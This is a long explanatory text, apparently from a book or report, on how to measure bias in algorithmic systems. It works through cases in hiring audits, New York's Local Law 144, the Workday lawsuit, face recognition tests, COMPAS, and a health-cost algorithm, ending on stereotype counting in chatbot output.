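Suppose a company uses one system to fill two jobs:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 180 of 600 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Job B | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 0.64 |

The system treats men and women identically within each job, yet the combined figures fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin because most of the women applied for job B, which is harder to get. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The usual remedy is to calculate the ratio for each job separately, which gives the right answer here.

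But it gives the wrong answer if the applicants did not choose their jobs. If they all applied to the company in general, and another part of the software read their résumés and sent most of the women to job B, the table would be exactly the same. The 0.64 would then describe what the company did to women, and the separate ratios of 1.00 would hide it.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the problem was the company's high school diploma requirement, which had an impact ratio of about 0.35 for Black men on statewide figures. An analyst who compared only applicants with diplomas might have found that the company treated Black and white men alike.

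Controlling for job grade, past pay or performance ratings carries the same risk. If managers promoted too few women, comparing men and women of the same grade removes the effect of those decisions from the results. Analysts cannot use a statistical test to decide which factors to control for, because the choice depends on how people came to differ in those factors and whether the job requires them.

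### Four million applications screened by one vendor

Vendors and employers seldom let outsiders see their hiring records. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask for confidential information to be removed but could not veto the research.

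The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored at least 0.5, about 58% of applicants. Employers could still consider the others, but were unlikely to because they received an average of 2,404 applications per position.

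Researchers at pymetrics had earlier combined all the applications and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues did the same and got the same result, with selection rates of 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. They then examined each position separately, as the federal guidelines do for jobs, and counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

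| Group | Selection rate, all positions | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Women | 55.1% | 17 (1.8%) | 0.6% |
| Men | 55.7% | 1 (0.1%) | 0.02% |

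The percentages of positions exclude those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. For Black applicants, that left 772 positions. The affected positions attracted more applications than most, so a tenth of positions accounted for a quarter of Black applications. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants to these positions at the rate of the most selected group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have advanced.

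Gender made little difference on its own. When Bommasani and colleagues divided applicants by both race and gender, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their group. Both figures are higher than the 26% for Black applicants overall, partly because each group is compared with the most selected of a larger number of groups. The disparities also varied by occupation. After correction, about 17% of computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 3% of sales positions.

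These are large, well-documented disparities in a deployed system. It is harder to say whether they amount to bias, because Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the games predicted performance. The design gives some reason to suspect bias, since a model that selects people who resemble current employees can carry forward whatever shaped the current workforce. But pymetrics tried to remove disparities from every model before using it. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company developed its models, so they do not know whether a fairer one would have served the employers equally well.

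*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the authors' summary for a wider audience, published by Stanford HAI, goes further than the paper by claiming that "these tools increase racial bias". That claim requires a human baseline, which the study doesn't have. The paper does mention that the 2022 field experiment found discrimination against Black names at 7% of positions, but that figure can't serve as the baseline because it comes from name tests, while the pymetrics figure compares real applicants who may differ in many ways. The summary also gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to the affected positions, but 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 31%.

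The data are also incomplete, since only 40% of applicants stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their count of affected people too low, and they are probably right, but the ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who answered differ from those who did not. Only 16% gave the United States as their country, and over half gave none, so the study applies an American rule to a worldwide pool. Its results are also weak evidence about language models that read résumés, because those models work very differently from the systems studied.

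#### One applicant, many rejections

A job seeker who meets one biased manager can apply elsewhere, but this helps less if the next employer uses the same screening tool. At pymetrics, an applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, and any model that assessed the applicant in that time reused them. Employers usually had their own models, but 42 models served more than one employer, so a rejection by one of these employers guaranteed rejection by the others using the same model.

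Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the decisions had been independent and each position had rejected 41.8% of applicants, the overall average, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with about one person in 6,000 if the decisions had been independent at that same rate. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful calculation using each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rates were still well above the result. However, 84% of all applicants applied just once, and only 522 applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% who got no recommendation were about 20 people.

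Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics results with those of the 2022 field experiment, where the employers did not share a single screener. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every employer rejected was about what independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess of universally rejected applicants at pymetrics may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening.

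This comparison is weaker than it looks because real applicants vary in quality, whereas the fictitious résumés in the field experiment were designed to be about equally appealing. Separate recruiters who judged real applicants accurately would also tend to reject the same people. Without a measure of quality, nobody can tell how much of the excess comes from sharing a tool and how much from applicants who suited none of the jobs they applied for.

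In a simulation that addresses part of this objection, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant was acceptable to at least 52 of them. The researchers then limited each applicant to models that had also assessed people with overlapping applications, a rough guide to the jobs that person might realistically apply for. An applicant had to try 25 of these models to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. These figures combine all applicants, so they show how a shared tool could spread a racial disparity across employers, but not how often it did.

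### What New York makes employers publish

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is meant to make selection rates public. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. For a tool that selects people, the audit reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that scores people, it reports the share of each group that scored above the median, and a ratio based on those shares. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

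The median is a poor guide when an employer interviews only the best few applicants, because a small difference in average scores matters more at a high cut-off, as with the retail chain's screener. If women's average score on that screener were a fifth of a standard deviation lower than men's, instead of a tenth, the audit would report a ratio of 0.85, but the ratio among the top 5% would be about 0.66.

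Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for published audits, because the city keeps no public collection of them. They found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering the period to early November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. An industry report found that over 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes some automated scoring or AI.

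These 98% of companies were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition, and outsiders cannot check. A company whose recruiters "also consider" a score can conclude that it doesn't have to publish anything. A missing audit might therefore mean that the employer is breaking the law, that the law does not cover its tool, or that it uses no such tool, so nobody knows the true rate of compliance. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem.

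The published audits are hard to interpret too. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group fell below four-fifths of the White rate, while the rest showed no clear pattern. In an earlier collection of 13 reports, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8, but the remaining 4% amount to about one low ratio per report. The same audits can therefore be described as having a 96% pass rate or as showing widespread failure.

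Missing data make both headline results doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues estimated the possible effect by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had selected all or none of them. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

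The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to contain results from the same analysis. An employer can therefore comply by posting figures that include few or none of its own decisions. Bommasani and colleagues object that the city's own example merges all positions and employers into one calculation, the method that made the disparities at pymetrics disappear. The law permits test data when an auditor has too little real data, and at least one auditor used randomly generated scores, which cannot show how the tool treats anyone.

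The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcement. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The Comptroller's staff also tested the city's telephone hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues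 collected.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without them. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's November advice to clients, reports that the department has since gained money and staff and that its new commissioner has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority.

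#### A vendor's 85%

Warden AI, a company that sells bias audits of hiring software, reports that 85% of the models it audited met its fairness threshold. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the New York finding that 53% of audits contained a ratio below 0.8, because the first figure counts models and the second counts audits. The New York audits show that a pass rate depends heavily on whether one counts ratios, tools or positions.

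Warden has a commercial interest in the result, since its customers want evidence that their products are fair. Its sample also consists of systems submitted to it for auditing, and a vendor that expects to fail has little reason to pay for a test. The share of systems in use that would meet the threshold could well be lower than 85%. The figure is evidence that a vendor can build a hiring model that passes this kind of test, although 15% of the models failed even in this self-selected sample.

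### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that it would not otherwise publish. The most closely watched one in this field is against Workday, whose software is used by more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). The case now includes other plaintiffs and proposed claims about sex discrimination.

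The court has so far ruled only on whether and how the case may proceed. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for a collective action on age discrimination, which allowed people to be notified and to join, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The claims under California law could also go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. A refusal to dismiss means only that a claim could succeed if the plaintiffs prove the facts they allege.

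On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and reject the plaintiffs' proposed wider classes, which cover race, sex, age and disability. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions and argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the collective. Workday adds that two companies built the three features at issue, using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. The hearing on the age collective is set for 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

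No court has decided whether Workday's software is biased, so the case is evidence of an accusation serious enough to litigate, not proof of bias. Measuring each job separately can reveal disparities that a combined figure hides, as the pymetrics data show. But Workday's argument about differences between customers points to a drawback of this approach. If the disparities vary from job to job, it becomes harder for thousands of applicants to argue that they suffered the same wrong and should sue together.

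### A credit card and a job advert

Lending raises the same question about which people to compare. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, had given him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others told similar stories. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally received similar outcomes. The department criticised the bank's customer service and its failure to explain decisions clearly.

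Spouses who share their money can still have different credit histories, for instance if one has only ever been an additional user on the other's card. The complaint was therefore a poor test of whether the bank treated similar applicants alike. The department's analysis was a much better test, but it controlled for credit history, which may itself reflect an older inequality in which spouse's name was on a couple's accounts. Its finding clears the bank of treating similar applicants differently, but does not show that women and men had equal access to credit.

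Job adverts can create a disparity before anyone applies. Suppose a platform shows an advert to 900 men and 100 women, a tenth of each group apply, and the employer selects half of the applicants from each group. The impact ratio calculated from the employer's records will be 1.0, even though the employer selected nine men for every woman.

Only the platform knows exactly who could have seen an advert, so outside auditors can't calculate selection rates directly. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann instead compared pairs of adverts for jobs that required similar qualifications but employed different proportions of men and women. One pair advertised delivery jobs at Domino's, where most drivers were men, and Instacart, where most were women. The researchers aimed both adverts at the same audience at the same time, so that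 differences in who was online would affect both equally. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the people shown the Domino's advert than of those shown the Instacart advert. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

The jobs needed similar qualifications, so those requirements cannot explain the difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence of bias than a count of who saw a mechanic's advert, because more men than women may be qualified mechanics. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had made a prohibited distinction by sex in showing job adverts to Dutch Facebook users. Unlike the rulings so far in the Workday case, this one decided whether discrimination had occurred, though the institute's rulings are not legally binding.

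## Comparing error rates between groups

The pymetrics records show whom the software recommended but not who would have done the job well, so they were not enough to determine whether the disparities were bias. Comparing error rates requires that missing information. An analyst checks each of a system's outputs against what turned out to be true and counts the mistakes separately for each group.

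Suppose a program screens 1,000 people for a disease that 300 of them have:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 210 | 140 | 350 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 560 | 650 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of healthy people the program wrongly flags, here 140 of 700, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of sick people it misses, 90 of 300, or 30%. Precision is the share of flagged people who are sick, 210 of 350, or 60%.

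A healthy patient wants a low false positive rate, a sick patient wants a low false negative rate, and a doctor deciding how to act on a flag wants high precision. Who is harmed also depends on what a flag leads to, since the people the program misses are harmed if it leads to treatment, and the people it wrongly flags are harmed if it leads to an arrest.

### Guessing gender and matching faces

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and graded each person's skin tone. They then had commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classify each face as male or female. IBM's software had the highest error rate, misclassifying 34.7% of darker-skinned women but only 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men across the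 three products was 0.8%. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17% for IBM and 1.5% for Microsoft. Amazon's software, which the first audit had not included, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

Police and border officials mostly use face recognition for another task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Software can do that without classifying anyone's gender, so a high error rate at one task is weak evidence of a high error rate at the other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested matching directly in 2019, using nearly 200 algorithms and more than 18 million photographs, and found that the accuracy of most of the algorithms differed between demographic groups. According to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue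 of 'bias' in facial biometrics*, NIST also urged caution in drawing conclusions from earlier studies by Buolamwini and others.

In face matching, a false positive links photographs of two different people, and a false negative fails to link two photographs of the same person. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, attributes the two errors to different causes. False negatives depend heavily on picture quality. A camera may underexpose dark skin or catch a very tall person at a bad angle, and better photography can fix both problems. False positives differ between groups even in excellent pictures, because some algorithms give higher similarity scores to two different people from one group than to two different people from another. This may be because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from the group with higher scores.

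An algorithm counts two photographs as a match when their similarity score is above a threshold. To compare algorithms, NIST sets each one's threshold so that the algorithm wrongly matches 3 pairs in 100,000 overall. It then measures how often the algorithm wrongly matches strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth. These strangers are harder to tell apart than strangers chosen at random, because few algorithms would confuse an elderly Polish man with a young Kenyan woman.

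The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that error rates can differ between groups by an alarming ratio and still be tiny. In one example from NIST, an algorithm wrongly matched Black women 0.1% of the time, ten times its rate for white men. The argument is reasonable for a passport gate, which compares a traveller with one photograph, but weak for a search, which compares one photograph with many. If an officer compares a Black woman's photograph with those of 1,000 other Black women, and each comparison has an independent 0.1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. For a white man and 1,000 other white men, it is about 10%. Police can set a stricter threshold for a search. Some search software also does not make separate comparisons, so NIST advises testing that software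 on actual searches.

### Thresholds in British policing

British police forces search a national database of about 19 million custody photographs roughly 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an official test of the facial recognition software. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, reports the full results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets to search about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between men and women of three ethnic groups. The volunteer's photograph was in the test database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914, where any match was a false positive.

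| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people is more than 100 times the rate for White people, a gap of 5 percentage points. At 0.70, it is only about four times as high, but the gap is 39 percentage points. The ratio therefore reflects the choice of threshold as much as the algorithm. The ratio at 0.80 is also imprecise, because the rate for White people is close to zero and only 60 Black women took part.

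At a threshold of 0.90, the false positives disappeared, but the software missed more of the people it should have found: 13% of Black people, 9% of White people and 2% of Asian people. Raising the threshold replaced one racial gap with another, though the new one is less likely to put an innocent person under suspicion.

A false positive puts someone in the database at risk, usually someone from the same group as the person in the search photograph. Who is wrongly listed as a candidate therefore depends partly on whom the police search for. The laboratory reweighted its results at a threshold of 0.70 to match national arrest figures. Black people then made up about 10% of the people searched for but 25% of the top candidates wrongly returned, while White people made up 83% of the people searched for and 43% of the wrong candidates. With equal numbers of searches for every group, the Black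 share of wrong candidates was 49%. The laboratory points out that the mix of searches can matter more than the algorithm. Even with the arrest-based mix, however, the disparity is large.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced possible matches from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches were presumably correct, but the figures do not show how many. Neither the Home Office nor the National Police Chiefs' Council would say which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office says the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. If that figure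 comes from the same test, the threshold was probably about 0.80 or lower, where the racial gaps are large.

The Home Office also says that trained staff check every possible match and that investigators must look for other evidence. But police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators had treated matches as evidence without enough further checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches when Wilding and Boffey wrote, though nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match.

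The government has bought a replacement from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the software made no errors of either kind, for any group, across a wide range of thresholds. This is strong evidence that large racial gaps are avoidable. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike much CCTV footage, and the real database is about a hundred times larger than the test database. Zero errors in about 3,900 searches is compatible with a true false positive rate of nearly 0.1%, which could rise to several per cent with the larger database.

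Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software on video of volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 55, which some police forces have used, it found no statistically significant differences between groups and judged the software equitable. However, the test produced only seven false alerts at that threshold, all from three people, two Black and one Asian. That is too few to establish a racial gap or rule one out.

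At a threshold of 50, the differences between groups were significant, and Black women had the highest false positive rate. The laboratory judged this setting inequitable with a watchlist of 18,000 people but equitable with one of 1,800. A shorter list gives fewer chances of a false match, so the rate for Black women falls from about 1 in 375 to 1 in 3,750. Police guidance suggests a limit of 1 in 1,000. The relative gap between groups is the same with both lists, so "equitable" here means that false alerts are rare enough to be tolerable, even though they are still more common for some groups than others.

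In a field study in Essex, Cambridge University researchers also found a difference in correct matches. They reported in March 2026 that Essex Police's live facial recognition system was significantly more likely to correctly identify Black participants on the watchlist than those from other groups, according to Computer Weekly. Four of the six false positives also involved Black people, who accounted for 23.8% of observations, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. If false positives were equally likely for everyone, at least four out of six would involve Black people about 3% of the time. The researchers called the false-positive result suggestive rather than conclusive. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, confirms that Essex Police paused its deployments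 over potential accuracy and bias risks.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Some American courts use COMPAS, which scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, when deciding bail and sentences. The company Northpointe, now Equivant, developed the score from questionnaires and criminal records, and race is not an input. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They checked who faced a new charge within two years and treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

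| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Charged again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its criticism of COMPAS on the two error rates. Among people who did not face a new charge, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did face a new charge, it had rated white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants.

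Northpointe's researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan replied to ProPublica in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016) that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Among flagged defendants, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants later faced a new charge, so a judge who read the flag the same way for both groups would not be making a racial mistake. They argued that ProPublica's error rates differed because the groups reoffended at different rates.

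Both sides had their numbers right. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how the measures constrain each other:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate, *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, and PPV (positive predictive value) is another name for precision.

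The formula follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 where half reoffend, a score with a false negative rate of 30% correctly flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders. If its precision is 60%, it wrongly flags two people for every three it correctly flags. That is about 233 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 47%. In another group of 1,000, 30% reoffend. With the same false negative rate and precision, the score correctly flags 210 people and wrongly flags 140 of the 700 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 20%, as in the disease example.

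The score is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders, but people in the first group who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the second. No adjustment can equalise all three measures if the groups reoffend at different rates and the score produces any false positives. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for numerical scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

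According to the formula, if COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%. The different rates of reoffending would still have produced a gap of 17 points, compared with the 21 that ProPublica found. A gap in false positive rates is therefore weak evidence that a score handles the two groups' information differently.

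Equal precision does not show that a score is fair either. A developer could use detailed records to flag people in one group and only postcodes to flag people in the other, and still choose cut-offs that made 60% of the flags in each group correct. People who were misjudged because the developer looked only at their postcode would have good reason to complain.

A court could equalise false positive rates by using a higher cut-off for Black defendants. It would then be treating defendants with the same score differently because of their race, which American law makes very hard to justify. Choosing between these measures partly means judging who should bear the harm from mistakes.

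The same arithmetic applies to human predictions. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave online volunteers short descriptions of defendants from the Broward data, with race omitted. The volunteers' pooled predictions were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Their false positive rates were 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants, a somewhat smaller gap than COMPAS had on the same cases. The volunteers were not judges, so this is only a rough human baseline, but the result makes it hard to attribute the whole disparity to software.

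### Spending as a stand-in for illness

COMPAS predicted something close to what judges wanted to know, but other programs predict things further from what their users care about. The retail chain's screener, for example, predicted how long managers stayed.

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex illnesses. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one such tool gave 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored in the top 3%.

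Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race, and did so about equally well for both groups. But at the same level of illness, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

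An audit that compared predicted spending with actual spending would have found no bias in the program. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias only when they checked the scores against illness, which was what the hospital cared about. In a simulation, they gave places held by healthier White patients to sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

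To isolate the effect of the target, the researchers also trained new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14% of the 3% of patients with the highest scores when the target was total spending, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The developer confirmed the disparity in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a prediction target that combined health and spending. The new target reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

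Diagnoses are a better target but still an imperfect one, because patients get them only after seeing a doctor. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the original gap was larger than the study measured. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed this by examining test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar, which also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

### When the record is wrong

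Calculating an error rate means treating some record as the truth. ProPublica counted new criminal charges as reoffending, but some people reoffend without getting caught, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 400 of whom reoffend, and the police arrest 300 of the reoffenders in the first group and 200 in the second. A score that predicted arrests perfectly would flag only the people arrested, and an audit based on arrest records would find no errors. But the score would miss 25% of the actual reoffenders in the first group and 50% in the second.

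The same records can also make an accurate score look biased. Suppose a score correctly identified all 400 reoffenders in each group and nobody else. An auditor using these records would count the reoffenders whom the police never caught as false positives. The auditor would find a false positive rate of 14% for the first group and 25% for the second, and conclude that the score was biased against the group that the police watched less.

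In Broward County, some of the difference between 51% and 39% may therefore reflect policing rather than behaviour. This problem is greater for drug possession, where arrests depend heavily on where officers look, than for shootings, which police usually learn about wherever they happen. An auditor can repeat the comparison for serious violent crime alone, but the estimates will be less certain because there are fewer cases.

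Records often lack outcomes for the people a system turned away. A lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and a hospital that sends a patient home may never find out whether it missed an illness. The available records therefore overrepresent people whom earlier decision-makers selected, and an error rate calculated from them may not apply to anyone else.

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, 2025) describes the city's attempt to build a fair model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city trained the model on past investigations, and the first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. Developers reweighted the training data, which largely closed the gap in tests. In a live pilot, the model instead wrongly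 flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and the city dropped the project. The past investigations covered people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, so they may not have represented new applicants well. The pilot cannot confirm that explanation, but it shows that a fairness correction can fail when a model is used on new applicants.

Errors seem easier to identify in medical imaging, since the disease is either present or not. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yuzhe Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models that look for disease in chest X-rays. Compared with radiologists, the models more consistently missed disease in disadvantaged groups, and they missed it even more often in Black women. The comparison with radiologists makes this better evidence than an error gap alone. However, the correct answers in such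 tests usually come from doctors who have read the same kind of image, so if doctors habitually overlook a sign of disease, missing it will not be counted as an error for either the models or the radiologists.

In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Emma Pierson, David Cutler and colleagues studied why Black patients with arthritis report more knee pain than White patients whose X-rays get the same grade from doctors. They trained a model to predict patients' reported pain, rather than the doctors' grades, from the X-rays. The standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the model's score accounted for 43%. Much of the damage was visible in the X-rays, but the grading system did not count it. An audit that treated the doctors' grades as correct would have counted the model's detection of this damage as an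 error.

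## Counting stereotypes in generated text and images

Many requests to a chatbot have no right answer, so researchers who suspect bias in the output can't calculate an error rate and usually count stereotypes instead. If a user asks for a story about a nurse and the nurse is a woman, the story isn't wrong. The same is true of a picture of a chief executive or a letter recommending a student.

Researchers choose prompts, have a model respond to each one many times, label the outputs, and compare the labels for different groups. They need many outputs because a chatbot's answer varies from one attempt to the next. A single story about a female nurse could be chance, but 480 out of 500 stories would show a pattern. The labeller can be a person, a word list or another language model. Many of the tests use pairs of prompts, as GENDER.ED's *Gendered by Design* explains, so they closely resemble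 the name tests used in hiring.

### How the method shapes the count

As in the hiring tests, results can depend on the wording of the prompt. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI of its own models, gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of answers depended on the user's name, but the difference between the names disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some". Asking a model to be fair is not a fully reliable remedy. In *Prompt-based Bias Control in Large Language Models*, Cassese, Puccetti and Esuli had people judge the output of three families of models and found that such a request had varying effects.

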